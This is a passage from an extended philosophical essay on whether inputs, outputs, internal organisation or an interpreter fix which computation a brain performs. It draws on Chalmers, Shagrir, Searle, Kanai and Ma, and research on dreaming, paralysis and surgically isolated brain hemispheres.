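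How many computations an actual brain performs is an open question. A neuron's firing rate varies over a range, so there may be more than one sensible threshold for counting it as active. But nobody has found a second way of grouping the brain's states that gives an equally complex and reliable automaton, let alone one sufficient for another mind.

### What physics leaves open

Hemmo and Shenker, in *The Multiple-Computations Theorem and the Physics of Singling Out a Computation*, argue that the problem does not depend on special gates. They present Putnam's result, and a more restricted one called the Multiple-Computations Theorem, as theorems of statistical mechanics. Statistical mechanics distinguishes a system's microstate, the exact condition of all its particles, from its macrostates, which are large groups of microstates that we treat as alike. A voltage range is a macrostate. The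 system follows one path through its microstates, but that path passes through different series of macrostates depending on where we draw the boundaries between them. The two thresholds in Shagrir's gate are a simple case of such boundaries.

Hemmo and Shenker argue that mere interaction with the environment cannot single out one computation from the many that a system implements. If we connect the gate to a lamp that lights above 2.5 V, the lamp responds to the OR reading. But a second lamp on the same wire could light only above 5 V, and would respond to the AND reading. The lamps are also made of particles, so we have to group their states too.

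They also criticise computational externalism, the view that facts outside a system help determine what it computes. They regard it as dualistic because, if all the physical facts about a brain and its surroundings are consistent with several computations, something beyond those facts must make one of them the right one. Chalmers can accept the theorem without singling out any computation, since he allows each sufficient automaton a mind of its own. The charge of dualism is aimed at people who want exactly one mind per brain. Those people would have to show that some physical relation between a brain and the world favours one grouping of the brain's states over the others. Showing that the brain and the world interact would not be enough.

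## Do inputs and outputs make one computation the right one?

The obvious proposal, grounding by inputs and outputs, is that causal links through the senses and muscles fix which computation a system performs. When a traffic light turns red, it changes the activity of cells in a driver's brain, and that activity makes her brake. Anyone who interprets those cells as playing chess has to explain why the chess moves result in braking. The proposal would rule out the claim that the wall runs WordStar, because WordStar takes in keystrokes and puts letters on a screen, and the wall has neither a keyboard nor a screen.

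### What Putnam conceded

When Putnam matched a rock to an automaton, he could group the rock's inner states however he liked. But he granted, as Chalmers reports, that we cannot map inputs and outputs at will, because our purposes usually restrict what may count as either. Shagrir points out that the effect of this concession depends on how we define inputs and outputs. If an input is any event that plays the right abstract role, a passing shadow could count as a keystroke, and Putnam's proof is easier to extend to rocks. If inputs have to arrive through particular physical organs, such as eyes or ears, a rock does not qualify because it has none.

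Putnam therefore claimed only that any system with the right input-output behaviour implements every automaton with that behaviour. He used the same method as for the rock. The system passes through a series of physical states as it receives inputs, and we label each physical state with the state the automaton would have reached after the same inputs. The outputs already match, because we chose a system with the right input-output behaviour.

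This result would remove one of the main reasons for preferring functionalism to behaviourism, the view that having a mind is just being disposed to behave in certain ways. Functionalists could say that two creatures that behave alike have different minds if different algorithms connect their inputs to their outputs. If Putnam is right, each creature runs both algorithms. He concluded that functionalism, if correct, "would imply behaviorism".

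### A device that prints zero

Chalmers objects, as he does with the rock, that Putnam's labels fit only the run that actually occurred. Labelling the states that other inputs would have produced is not enough to solve this, because two different histories may bring a system to the same physical state when the automaton's rules require different formal states.

Chalmers then repairs the argument by adding an input memory, a part that goes into a different state for every possible series of inputs, such as a roll of paper on which the system marks each input in order. Different histories now lead to different physical states, so we can label each history separately. We run the automaton on the inputs listed on the roll and use the state it reaches as the label. If the automaton has states it cannot reach from its starting state, we assign them to other positions of a dial, as in the earlier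 proof. Chalmers shows that any system with an input memory and a dial implements every finite-state automaton that shares its input-output behaviour.

His example is a device that always outputs zero. A second machine takes in a number and works out whether it is prime, but outputs zero at every step of the calculation and at the end, whatever the result. The two machines behave identically, although only the second does any arithmetic. Suppose we give the first device a roll of paper and a dial, and its inputs are numbers and the ticks of a timer. Part of the mapping might look like this:

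| Marks on the roll | Formal state we assign | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Start testing 9 | 0 |
| 9, tick | 9 ÷ 2 leaves 1 | 0 |
| 9, tick, tick | 9 ÷ 3 leaves 0, so 9 is not prime | 0 |
| 11 | Start testing 11 | 0 |
| 11, tick | 11 ÷ 2 leaves 1 | 0 |
| 11, tick, tick | 11 ÷ 3 leaves 2, so 11 is prime | 0 |

The device has not divided anything, but the mapping meets the counterfactual condition. If we had entered 11 instead of 9, the roll would have shown 11 and the labels for 11 would have applied. Chalmers finds this result counterintuitive but thinks we must accept it if we use finite-state automata. If minds depended on automata of this kind, any two people who behaved alike would be mentally alike, provided each carried a video camera to record inputs and a dial in a pocket.

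Chalmers's suggested condition of causal relevance might exclude the device with the roll of paper, because the roll has no effect on what the device prints. But it might also exclude the genuine prime tester, which prints zero whatever its divisions show. He relies instead on the combinatorial-state automaton. In a genuine tester, separate parts could hold the number, the divisor and the remainder, and each part would change in response to the others. The roll has no such parts, and a record could imitate them only by growing at the enormous rate he calculated. The two machines therefore differ in their inner organisation, which can't be determined from their inputs and outputs.

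Ned Block's lookup table raises the same problem for conversation. A lookup table is a list of ready-made answers. The version Chalmers discusses is a giant tree in which each input selects a branch and each branch stores an output. A large enough tree would answer any series of questions exactly as a particular person would, although the machine would do nothing except follow branches. Even with two possible inputs at each step, covering every series of 300 inputs would take 2³⁰⁰ branches, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, which is far more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

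Chalmers is not sure that a finite tree would implement the person's automaton, because its outermost branches lead to no further state, which breaks the automaton's rules. But he notes that human lives are finite too, and he finds it troubling that even an infinite table would be as conscious as we are. Our intuitions about a machine bigger than the universe may be unreliable. The device that prints zero is better evidence, because we fully understand what it does and it still counts as testing for primes.

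### The smallest automaton

Many automata can share the same input-output behaviour, but only one of them is the smallest. For example, a machine could read a string of 0s and 1s and count the 1s modulo 4, returning to 0 after 3. It outputs only whether the count is even or odd.

| State | Output | Next state after a 0 | Next state after a 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | even | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | odd | 1 | 2 |
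| 2 | even | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | odd | 3 | 0 |

Let b(x, w) be the output the machine gives if it starts in state x and receives the series of inputs w. Two states x and y are equivalent if b(x, w) = b(y, w) for every possible w, including the empty series. Suppose w contains k ones. From state 0 the machine ends at k modulo 4, and from state 2 it ends at k + 2 modulo 4. Since k and k + 2 are either both even or both odd, we can't tell from the outputs whether the machine started in 0 or 2, whatever the inputs. The same is true of 1 and 3. States 0 and 1 are not equivalent, because their outputs differ before any input arrives. If we merge the equivalent states, we get a machine with two states.

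| Merged state | Output | Next state after a 0 | Next state after a 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| E (0 and 2) | even | E | O |
| O (1 and 3) | odd | O | E |

Merging can't produce a conflict in the rules. If two states give the same outputs for every series of inputs, then the states they lead to on any given input do too, so we have merged those as well.

We would have reached the same two states from any other machine with this behaviour. Suppose a machine writes every input on a roll of paper and counts the 1s afresh each time. It has a different physical state for every history, but its future outputs depend only on whether the history contains an even or an odd number of 1s. The history can therefore affect future outputs in only two ways, so two states are necessary and sufficient. In general, if B(u) is the output after a history u, then each history u determines a function that takes any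 further series of inputs v to B(uv). The smallest automaton has one state for each distinct function. Any two smallest automata for the same behaviour are identical except for the names of their states.

This was a textbook result long before anyone applied it to consciousness, and Chalmers uses it in another argument that functionalism leads to behaviourism. He combines it with his principle that when two automata both produce a system's behaviour, the system has its cognitive properties because it implements the simpler one. Two people who behave alike both implement the same smallest automaton, so they would have the same cognitive properties. This argument works without video cameras or dials. Chalmers concludes that a functionalist who wants to avoid behaviourism has to reject either the principle or finite-state automata as the basis of cognition.

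### Canonical functionalism

Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Canonical Functionalism*, propose that functionalist theories of consciousness should be about the smallest automaton, which they call a system's canonical functional structure. To answer the charge that computation depends on an observer's labels, they define a state by what the system would do next under every possible series of inputs, whatever anyone calls it. Their example is a lift standing at floor 3 with its doors open and a request waiting from floor 7. From that state, one button may close the doors and another may start an emergency stop. If the controller can store this situation in either of two memory registers, and no series of inputs could reveal which one it used, the two physical states count as the same functional state.

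Kanai and Ma propose that if consciousness depends on functional organisation, two systems with the same canonical structure cannot differ in consciousness. They do not say which structures are conscious, or claim to have shown that any are. They also treat the full structure as an ideal, since nobody could try every possible series of inputs on a brain, and practical tests would need approximations.

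The merging that makes the structure unique also discards the mechanism. Our counter distinguished 0 from 2, but its smallest automaton does not. A person and a lookup table that would respond identically to every possible history likewise have the same canonical structure. Kanai and Ma accept this consequence, and say that anyone who denies that the table is conscious must name a further property it lacks. They also argue that a functionalist can't dismiss the Chinese Room just for being an odd mechanism if the man, his rulebook and his notes together would respond to every possible history as a Chinese speaker would.

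The structure is also unique only relative to a choice of inputs and outputs. Suppose we wire a bulb to the counter so that it lights whenever the count is 0. States 0 and 2 now have different outputs. States 1 and 3 also differ, because an input of 1 takes the machine from 3 to 0, which lights the bulb, but from 1 to 2, which leaves it dark. The smallest automaton therefore has four states, although the counting mechanism hasn't changed. Kanai and Ma say that a theory of consciousness has to specify which interactions matter, and that the theorist has no further freedom after that. But the choice could be hard to make for a person. Her outputs might include only her voluntary movements, or also her blushing and pupil width, and the wider list might separate inner states that the narrower one merges.

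### Putting the inside back

In *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, Kanai and Ma (2026) judge their original account incomplete for this reason. They now treat it as a special case that covers only a system's outer boundary. They argue that a fuller account should also cover what would happen if we intervened on the system's inner parts, and what we could read from those parts.

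They explain the difference with a small machine that has two memory cells, x and y. At each step it takes one input, u, and outputs the value in x. Then x takes y's old value, and y becomes 1 if exactly one of u and the old x was 1, and 0 otherwise. If both cells start at 0 and the input is always 1, the output is 0, 0, 1, 1, repeating. An "unfolded" circuit, which uses a new pair of components for every step, could produce the same outputs. As long as it has enough components for the series of inputs, no test of its outputs can distinguish it from the two-cell machine.

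Intervening on internal components can distinguish machines whose inputs and outputs match. If we hold cell y at 0, the first machine always outputs 0. In the unfolded circuit, no single component corresponds to y at every step. If we force to 0 the component that corresponds to y in the first step after the start, we only delay the pattern, and the outputs become 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1. To keep the output at 0, we would have to force a series of components. A lookup table of outputs has no counterpart to y unless its designer adds something that behaves like y, which would make it more than a table of outputs.

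Some theories hold that consciousness requires recurrence, in which activity loops back through the same parts. On those theories, the difference between the two circuits could matter. Kanai and Ma leave that question open. Functionalists may also disagree about how much of the mechanism matters for consciousness. Chandaria and colleagues distinguish at least five varieties of functionalism, each treating a different level of functional organisation as critical for consciousness.

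The fuller account also lacks a proof of uniqueness, the feature that made the original attractive. Kanai and Ma say the original proof does not carry over directly to the richer structure, and that finding a similar result is an open problem. They do limit which groupings of physical states count. For example, the groups must make a causal difference inside the system, and the present group, together with the input and any intervention, must determine the next group. These conditions exclude a grouping that someone reads into a rock. But they do not obviously rule out either of the two thresholds in Shagrir's ambiguous gate, because at each threshold the inputs' groups determine the output's group.

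### What the next device responds to

We could try to settle which computation the gate performs by looking at what its output does. Shagrir considers connecting it to an arm that moves if the output is above 2.5 V and otherwise stays still. The arm responds in the same way to the middle and high ranges, which gives us a reason outside the gate to group them together, but doesn't determine which group we call 1. If moving counts as 1, the gate computes OR. If staying still counts as 1, it computes AND, but this only exchanges the labels, which a functionalist about pain can ignore.

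Shagrir doesn't think this solves the problem in general. Suppose another arm stays still below 2.5 V, moves a little between 2.5 and 5 V and moves a lot above 5 V. We can group the small movement with the large one or with no movement, and each choice gives the gate a different computation. The ambiguity is now in the arm as well as the gate. Looking at what the arm affects doesn't remove it. If the output is a door that opens only when the arm moves a lot, the threshold is 5 V, but if it is a bell that rings at the slightest movement, the threshold is 2.5 V. Physics doesn't determine which of these effects is the output.

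One reply is to distinguish all three movements because they have different effects, so that the gate performs a single operation on three values. Shagrir considers it ad hoc to tie minds to the most detailed automaton, but here the arm gives us a reason to keep the detail. The reply is weaker if the arm responds to only some of the gate's distinctions, because we then have to choose between describing the gate alone and describing the gate with its arm.

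We could instead require a specific physical output, such as muscle contraction. Shagrir objects that a robot with metal arms could then never perform the same computation as a person, or have the same kind of mind, though he allows that the two kinds of arm might share some other physical property. The requirement would also make the mind depend more on inputs and outputs and less on internal organisation, which again brings functionalism closer to behaviourism. Shagrir also cites Peter Godfrey-Smith's view that physical inputs and outputs do not by themselves block every argument that implementation is trivial.

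### Content, function or structure

Philosophers of computation have proposed several ways to choose among the computations that a device implements. In other work, Shagrir appeals to content, meaning what the device's states represent. Suppose the gate belongs to a robot and receives signals from a sensor on each side. If any voltage above 2.5 V represents an obstacle, the gate computes OR and signals when there is an obstacle on at least one side. If only voltages above 5 V represent an obstacle, the gate computes AND and signals when there are obstacles on both sides.

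This is a natural way to describe robots, and perhaps brains, but it is of little use for explaining minds by computation. If states represent things only because someone has a mind, the explanation is circular. Shagrir himself says that describing inputs and outputs by their content would defeat the purpose of the computational theory, which is to account for minds without presupposing meaning.

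Gualtiero Piccinini appeals to function instead. On his mechanistic account, a computer is a mechanism whose function is to transform certain physical states according to a rule, and we identify its computation partly by how it interacts with its surroundings. These may be as close as a computer's keyboard and display or a person's sensory receptors and muscle fibres. A heart makes noise as well as pumping blood, but only pumping is its function. Similarly, a circuit might implement both AND and OR while only one of them contributes to what the animal or machine that contains it does.

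Shagrir sees two ways to apply this to minds. The first is to say that the gate still performs both computations, but its links to the outside determine which one contributes to a mind. The computation alone would then not be enough for a mind. The second is to count the outside events as part of the computation, but we would then have to group those events too, as with the arm. Neither option is an objection to Piccinini, who is not trying to show that computation is enough for a mind. A functionalist might also accept the first option and say that consciousness requires the right computation in the right causal setting. That would give up computational functionalism as this debate usually defines it, but a silicon machine in the right setting could still be conscious.

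Dimitri Coelho Mollo keeps Piccinini's framework but identifies a computation by function alone, and uses the details of the mechanism to tell which systems compute. This suits functionalists, because devices made of different materials can have the same function. But functionalists still have to say which of a device's effects belong to its function. Natural selection might determine this for an animal, but then whether the animal's toothache hurts now would depend on what helped its ancestors survive, which would be strange.

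Joe Dewhurst argues that the physical structure of a device is enough to tell one computational state from another, without appeal to content or function. On his view, the ambiguous gate has one pattern of responses to voltages, and we add the logical descriptions AND and OR. This removes the ambiguity without an interpreter, but, as with Egan's answer, functionalists still have to say which physical differences between neurons and water pipes to ignore.

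Bishop and Nasuto argue that computation still depends on an observer even in the mechanistic accounts, because an observer has to choose how to group physical states and where to draw the system's boundary. David Kaplan and Carl Craver proposed a rule that the parts of a model must correspond to parts of the mechanism it describes. Bishop and Nasuto think this rule limits the descriptions an observer can give but does not remove the observer. But people can choose a standard without deciding what meets it, as with the stone and the one-kilogram line.

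### The robot reply

Links to the world might supply meaning as well as select a computation. The idea that they supply meaning is behind the robot reply to the Chinese Room argument. Bishop and Nasuto explain that people who give this reply grant, at least for the sake of argument, that the room understands no Chinese, but blame its isolation. If the same program controlled a robot with a camera and limbs, rain could make the robot produce the symbol for rain, and the symbol could make it open an umbrella. The symbol would then have a connection with rain that it lacks in the room.

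Searle replied that people who argue this concede his main point, because they accept that thinking is "not solely a matter of formal symbol manipulation". He also denied that the camera and limbs would help. If we put the man inside the robot, the camera just gives him more symbols, and the motors respond to the symbols he hands out. He doesn't know that any of them have to do with rain, so he still understands no Chinese.

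The concession is real, and Shagrir finds the same one in the first way of applying Piccinini's account to minds. It defeats the claim that a program is enough for understanding wherever it runs, but a program with the right causal links could still be enough. Searle's second argument is weaker. He infers that because the man inside the robot does not understand, the robot does not either. Chalmers would reject this inference, as he does for the room.

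### The transduction fallacy

Alexander Lerchner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, extends Searle's criticism from understanding to experience. According to Bishop and Nasuto, he divides a robot's activity into three stages. First, a sensor turns something physical, such as heat, into a voltage, which a converter that somebody has calibrated turns into digital states. The program then operates on those states. Finally, motors turn the results back into physical force. The program deals only with numbers, not the heat itself, so Lerchner thinks the robot's core is as cut off from the world as the man in the room. He calls it the "transduction fallacy" to assume that a program's operations on such numbers could produce a subject who feels anything.

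However, human skin also converts heat into another form. Receptor cells respond to warmth by changing the rate of nerve impulses, and the brain receives those impulses, not the warmth. If conversion alone cut a system off from the world, it would cut us off too. Lerchner therefore needs to identify some other difference between the robot and the person.

Lerchner (2026), in *The Abstraction Fallacy*, grants that a transistor can settle at 5 V without anyone's help, but argues that the voltage is a symbol only if an experiencing agent, whom he calls the mapmaker, assigns it a place in an alphabet. On this view, the program is a description that people give of the voltages, and adding sensors and motors does not turn that description into an experience. Bishop and Nasuto similarly distinguish signals, which cause responses, from symbols, which have meaning for people. They think a robot's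 circuits contain only signals.

A functionalist who follows Chalmers can agree about the signals. Heat at the sensor can change the physical parts of the middle stage and make the robot pull its arm away, even if nobody treats the voltages as numbers. That stage is cut off from the world only if a computation is just somebody's description, which is the claim in dispute. The objection about sensors and motors therefore depends on Lerchner's wider argument that computation needs a mapmaker.

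Searle and Lerchner are nevertheless right that sensors and motors can help to fix which computation a robot performs without showing that the computation produces experience. Sensors and motors don't fully fix the computation either. A given set of inputs and outputs determines one smallest automaton, but we have to choose where the inputs begin. For human vision, we could start with the light at the eye or the impulses in the optic nerve, and the smallest automaton might differ. If the inner workings matter to consciousness, the smallest automaton also leaves out too much, because a brain and a table of answers could produce the same behaviour. Grounding rules out walls and most rival interpretations of a working brain, but only the causal organisation inside can distinguish the mechanisms that remain.

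## What about a mind cut off from the world?

Someone who dreams of driving may see a red light and brake, although there is no traffic light and her foot does not move. Bayne, Seth and Massimini explain in *Are There Islands of Awareness?* (2020) that during dreams the brain blocks signals from the senses and inhibits the nerve cells that drive the muscles. If links to the world determine which computation a brain performs, something must also determine it during the dream.

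Dreams are not a serious problem for grounding, because the dreamer's links to the world are still in place. An alarm clock would wake the dreamer, and whether a system implements a computation depends on what it would do. But the dream then depends partly on connections that are idle at the time, and Maudlin could not accept that a toothache depends on idle connections.

Drugs and illness can cut more of the links. At some doses, the anaesthetic ketamine blocks signals from the outside world and the body, so surgeons can operate. Yet Bayne and colleagues report that patients may have vivid and sometimes terrifying experiences. In locked-in syndrome, damage to the brainstem usually leaves a person able only to blink and move her eyes up and down, and some patients lose even that. Severe Guillain–Barré syndrome, a disease of the nerves outside the brain, can paralyse the whole body and block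 most sensation, so that the patient appears brain-dead. Some people who recovered remembered being vividly conscious while completely paralysed.

People who are totally paralysed do not always have a clear mind, however. *Disorder of consciousness rather than complete Locked-In Syndrome* describes people in the last stage of amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, which destroys the nerve cells that control movement. One patient's brain still showed signs of awareness in listening tasks three months after the patient last communicated, but those signs were gone by a later test.

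### Moving the boundary inward

Chalmers considers a person who is blind, deaf and completely paralysed but still has a mind. He argues that she can still implement an automaton with inputs and outputs, because both can be located inside her body. Stimulation of her optic nerve, her visual cortex or some other internal system can count as input, and a signal from her brain's motor areas can count as output even if no muscle moves. Her visual cortex rarely receives any stimulation, but if it did, her state would change in interesting ways. He thinks this sensitivity distinguishes her from a wind-up toy.

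This reply raises the question of who draws the boundary between the computation and its surroundings. Visual signals pass from the retina along the optic nerve to the thalamus, a relay deep in the brain, and then to the visual cortex. We can treat the signals at any of these stages as the inputs, and everything earlier then belongs to the surroundings. We could even treat the visual cortex as part of the surroundings of the frontal lobes.

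A rule could make the boundary objective, for example by placing it where healthy tissue begins. But if two people had identical brains, and one had lost her retinas while the other had lost her optic nerves, the rule would give them different computations, although no visual signals reach either brain. Moving the boundary inward also makes grounding less informative. A red light that makes a driver brake is evidence against reading her brain as playing chess. But if the input is only a pattern of activity in her cortex, we have to decide how to group such patterns, just as we had to decide how to group the voltages in Shagrir's gate.

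Chalmers can accept this because he allows a brain to implement many automata at once, each with its own boundary. But it is a problem for anyone who wants to use inputs and outputs to single out one computation as the right one.

Chalmers's alternative answer relies on a combinatorial-state automaton without inputs or outputs. The paralysed woman's brain meets many conditions of the form "if this neuron were in a different state, those neurons would respond differently", and he suggests that this is why she has a mind.

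This avoids the boundary question but gives up grounding. If her internal organisation is enough for her experiences now, it was presumably enough before she lost her senses. If instead outside links fix the computation in healthy people and internal structure takes over when those links fail, then damage to her optic nerve would change what makes her computation the right one, even if it changed nothing in the parts of her brain involved in a toothache.

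### Islands of awareness

The patients who described their experiences could do so because they had regained some connection with the world. Bayne and colleagues ask whether a brain, or part of one, could be conscious without any such connection. They call this an island of awareness, a stream of consciousness that is not shaped by sensory input and cannot be expressed in movement.

The closest real case to a brain in a vat comes from an experiment by Vrselja and colleagues, who removed the brains of pigs up to four hours after death and connected them to a machine that supplied oxygen and nutrients. They restored circulation and some nerve cell functions for several hours. They also detected spontaneous activity at synapses, but no organised electrical activity across the brain. Bayne and colleagues note that organised activity may have been absent because the solution used in the experiment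 suppresses neural activity. Another possible island is the cerebral organoid, a piece of tissue that is grown from stem cells and resembles parts of a developing human brain.

Hemispherotomy, an operation for severe epilepsy, provides a case in living people. Surgeons disconnect a damaged hemisphere, or a large part of one, from the rest of the brain but leave it in the skull with its blood supply. The patient can talk about what the connected hemisphere experiences, but the isolated hemisphere can't control any muscles or answer questions.

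Colombo, Favaro and colleagues (2025), in *Hemispherotomy leads to persistent sleep-like slow waves in the isolated cortex*, examined electrical recordings from ten children who had this surgery in Milan. Seven had a whole hemisphere disconnected, and three had a large region at the back and side of one disconnected. Hospital staff had made the recordings for clinical purposes while the children were awake, using 19 electrodes on the scalp. Each child had one recording from the year before surgery and another from 7 to 35 months after. The researchers analysed at least three minutes of each recording without signs of epileptic activity.

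After surgery, slow waves below 2 Hz became stronger in the isolated cortex of all ten children. The power of the signal also fell more steeply from low to high frequencies than it had before surgery. This slope is usually steeper in deep sleep and under anaesthesia than in wakefulness. In a comparison with recordings from 44 children without neurological abnormalities, the isolated cortex fell between the two deeper stages of non-REM sleep, while the connected hemisphere was closest to wakefulness. Unlike the cortex of sleeping children, however, the isolated cortex lacked spindles, the short bursts of activity that the thalamus helps to produce during sleep, and its slow waves were smaller and longer.

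Colombo and colleagues conclude that the pattern is consistent with absent or reduced consciousness. Their caution is right, because slow waves do not always mean that experience has stopped. In a survey they cite, people reported no experience in about 70% of cases in the deepest non-REM sleep, but a substantial minority reported some. People with Angelman syndrome, a rare genetic condition, can have strong slow waves while awake. Massimini, who worked on the study, says in Scientific American's *Can a severed brain remain conscious?* that slow waves are a proxy for unconsciousness, but "that's not watertight".

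The evidence from brain scans is less clear. Blauwblomme, Demertzi and colleagues (2020), in *Complete hemispherotomy leads to lateralized functional organization and lower level of consciousness*, studied two young patients and found that the isolated hemisphere still had organised networks. Bauer, Gauvry and colleagues (2026), in *Default-mode network activity is retained in the isolated hemisphere*, scanned 26 patients but could analyse only eight isolated hemispheres, because the others had too much damage in the relevant areas. In those eight, activity still rose and fell together across the default-mode network, a group of regions that is more active when people daydream or remember, although the network's usual opposition to other regions was weaker.

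Bauer and colleagues regard this network as necessary for consciousness but not sufficient. It can persist in deep sleep and under anaesthesia. Its necessity is doubtful too, since Colombo and colleagues point out that psychedelic drugs can disrupt it while people have vivid experiences.

Even if the isolated cortex has no experiences, that doesn't show that experience requires links to the world, because the surgery also cuts the cortex off from the brainstem and thalamus, which help to keep it awake. The connected hemisphere lost its links to the other side of the brain but kept its links to the brainstem and thalamus, and its activity did not slow significantly. Colombo and colleagues therefore attribute the slow waves mainly to the loss of signals from below the cortex.

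Bayne and colleagues had already asked what those signals contribute. The signals may only switch the cortex on. In that case, electrical or chemical stimulation might replace them, and an isolated hemisphere could become conscious. But activity below the cortex may be part of consciousness itself. Then a hemisphere alone could not be conscious, though a whole brain in a vat still might be.

An island cannot report what it experiences, so no recording from it can be checked against a report. Bayne and colleagues suggest stimulating the cortex with a magnetic pulse and measuring how complex its response is. This method has detected consciousness in people who were dreaming or under ketamine, and who could confirm it afterwards. A published reply, *Islands of Awareness or Cortical Complexity?* (2020), questions whether such a measure is about subjective experience at all. Extending the measure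 from people who can report to tissue that cannot is reasonable, but the inference weakens as the tissue becomes less like a normal brain.

Convincing evidence of a conscious island would show that consciousness does not need continuous exchange with the world. It would not rule out every kind of grounding, because the island would still respond if someone stimulated it, and a human hemisphere or a revived pig's brain was once connected to eyes and ears.

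### A brain with no past

Perhaps a brain's past links to the world determine what it computes now. The activity in a dreamer's visual cortex would then count as processing a red light because similar activity occurred when she saw real ones. This explanation works equally well for a paralysed patient and for a brain that someone has just put in a vat.

Philosophers often explain meaning in a similar way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism and Self-Knowledge*, several theories hold that a concept has its content because of causal relations to something in the environment. In Donald Davidson's Swampman story, lightning strikes the Florida Everglades and, by pure chance, a molecule-for-molecule copy of Davidson assembles itself. The copy has no past, and Davidson thought it could not mean anything by the word "house" because it had never learned the word.

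Teleosemantics is the theory that what a mental state represents depends on a function it acquired through evolution or learning. According to *Teleosemantics and Swampman*, the theory implies that Swampman's mental states have no content, or that he has no mental states at all, "except perhaps phenomenal states". Grounding by history rules out that exception, because if consciousness depends on which computation a brain runs, and only the brain's past can fix the computation, then a new duplicate has no experiences.

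Suppose the lightning copies a woman with a toothache. The copy has the same inflamed nerve and the same brain activity, and she holds her jaw and asks for a dentist. Her apparent memories are plausibly false, and her words plausibly don't refer to anything yet, but it is much harder to believe that her tooth doesn't hurt. Anyone who thinks the pain starts only once she has enough history has to say how much is enough, and why the pain would start when nothing special is happening in her brain.

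Defenders of the historical view could reply that intuitions about such a freak event are unreliable, and that some properties do depend on the past. A perfect forgery of a banknote, for example, is still not genuine. But we distinguish forgeries from genuine notes because we have rules about who may print money. The past can affect what a brain does now only through the traces it has left there, and the duplicate has all the same traces. Defenders therefore need to explain why the origin of those traces should matter to whether the duplicate feels pain. They could say instead that history determines only what thoughts are about, but then something else has to determine the computation that matters for experience.

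### One brain, two sets of sensors

A brain in a vat need not be isolated. Suppose its nerves are connected to a computer that simulates a city. When a simulated traffic light turns red, electrodes send the optic nerve the same impulses that a real light would produce. The brain sends the impulses for pressing a brake pedal, and the simulated car slows down. This brain has inputs and outputs, and they affect each other as they would on a real street.

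Whether a brain fed by a driving simulation runs the same computation as a real driver's brain depends on where the inputs begin. If they begin at the optic nerve, the computations are the same. If they begin with the objects that cause the nerve impulses, the computations differ, because the driver's brain responds to lamps and cars while the other responds to the contents of a computer's memory. The second description may be the right one for what the brain's thoughts are about. But if it also determined experience, the red light could look different in the simulation even though every neuron fired in the same way.

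Shagrir's ambiguous gate makes the problem more precise. Suppose a brain contains one, fed by two obstacle sensors. The original sensors give 1 V when the way is clear, 3 V for a soft obstacle and 7 V for a hard one. An engineer replaces them with sensors that give 1 V in clear air, 3 V in fog and 7 V for any obstacle. If the digit 1 stands for an obstacle, a voltage counts as 1 above 2.5 V with the original sensors and above 5 V with the replacements.

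| Voltages in | Voltage out | Original sensors | Replacement sensors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 V and 7 V | 3 V | 0 OR 1 = 1 | 0 AND 1 = 0 |
| 3 V and 7 V | 3 V | 1 OR 1 = 1 | 0 AND 1 = 0 |
| 7 V and 7 V | 7 V | 1 OR 1 = 1 | 1 AND 1 = 1 |

We can arrange the surroundings so that fog appears where there would have been a soft obstacle. The voltages, and everything else that happens inside the system, are then the same with either set of sensors. If the sensors determine whether the gate computes AND or OR, and that matters to experience, then replacing them changes the experience without changing anything in the brain. Someone who relies on grounding has to accept this change, even though the subject could not notice or report it.

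### Evidence of a computation, or part of it?

Supporters of grounding therefore face a dilemma. They can say that links to the world help determine which computation a brain runs. If that computation determines experience, then experience depends on things outside the brain at that moment, or on the brain's past. Or they can say that something inside the brain determines which computation it runs, and that inputs and outputs are only evidence of which one it is.

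Externalists about consciousness, as Bayne and colleagues describe them, think its physical basis extends through the body into the environment. They are unlikely to believe in islands of awareness, and a clear case of one would count against their view. Most theories of consciousness instead assume that its basis lies entirely in the brain and that the body and the world only affect it causally.

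Outside dependence is more popular as an account of computation. *Miscomputing Individualistically* calls it the dominant position, and contrasts it with the view that, given the laws of nature, a system's physical structure fixes its computations. Harbecke and Shagrir note that some mechanists, including Dewhurst and Coelho Mollo, reject outside dependence. If the dominant position is right, two identical brains can compute different things because they are connected to different sensors. A neuroscientist can accept this without implying that the brains feel different, but a functionalist who ties experience to computation can't, unless she has a narrower kind of computation in mind.

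Treating inputs and outputs as evidence fits everyday practice. We find out what a computer is doing by looking at its screen, but the program keeps running when the screen is off. In *Computational Externalism*, Richmond asks whether neuroscientists can understand the brain's computational structure from its internal causes alone, or must also study its surroundings. Even if the surroundings do not help determine which computation a brain performs, researchers might need to study behaviour to discover it.

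On this view, the wall would not run WordStar even if someone attached a keyboard and a screen. A dreamer, a paralysed patient and a duplicate can all have experiences if their brains have the right causal organisation. But then we cannot use links to the outside world to choose between two interpretations that fit that organisation equally well. A functionalist who finds a gate like Shagrir's in a brain must give an internal reason to prefer one threshold, show that the difference does not matter to experience, or accept that the brain performs both computations.

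## Does computation need an interpreter?

Functionalists who appeal to the brain's causal organisation still have to answer Searle's main claim, that even a system with the right organisation computes only relative to an interpreter. This is a problem for functionalism only if the interpreter contributes something that matters to experience.

### Motion and meaning

Critics of Searle have compared computation with motion. Speed is a relation between an object and a frame of reference, or standpoint for measuring positions. A passenger asleep on a train is at rest relative to her seat but moving at 100 kilometres an hour relative to the track, and she would be even if nobody were awake to notice. For any other speed below the speed of light, there is a frame of reference relative to which she has that speed. If we applied Searle's reasoning about the wall to motion, we would infer that she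 is moving at every speed at once, or that she has no speed until somebody measures it, and nobody accepts either conclusion.

Meaning works in a similar way. The word "gift" means a present in English and poison in German. For any meaning we choose, there could be a language in which the word has that meaning, but it does not follow that the word means everything. Languages exist only because people use them, but an English speaker who thinks the word on a German bottle means a present is still mistaken.

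On this comparison, implementation is a relation between a physical system, a computation and a mapping. The table lamp implements the two-state automaton under a mapping that treats touching contacts as ON. It does not implement the automaton under a mapping that treats touching contacts as ON before noon and OFF afterwards, because the formal state would change at noon without a push. People can think of either mapping, but which one works depends on the lamp's causes and effects, so the definition does not need the observer that Searle brings in.

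The wall argument also causes trouble for Searle's own position. Suppose that a system runs a program, without further qualification, whenever somebody could read it that way. The wall would then be in state A of some program under one reading and in state B under another. But a Turing machine can't be in two states at once, so going from A to B is a real change. A desktop computer also has countless possible readings, so it too would be in A and B at once, and no step would count as a change of state. Nothing would run any program. Searle can avoid this result by saying that a computer runs Word only relative to the reading its users adopt. But that makes implementation relative to a mapping, and he needs a further reason to think that somebody has to adopt the mapping.

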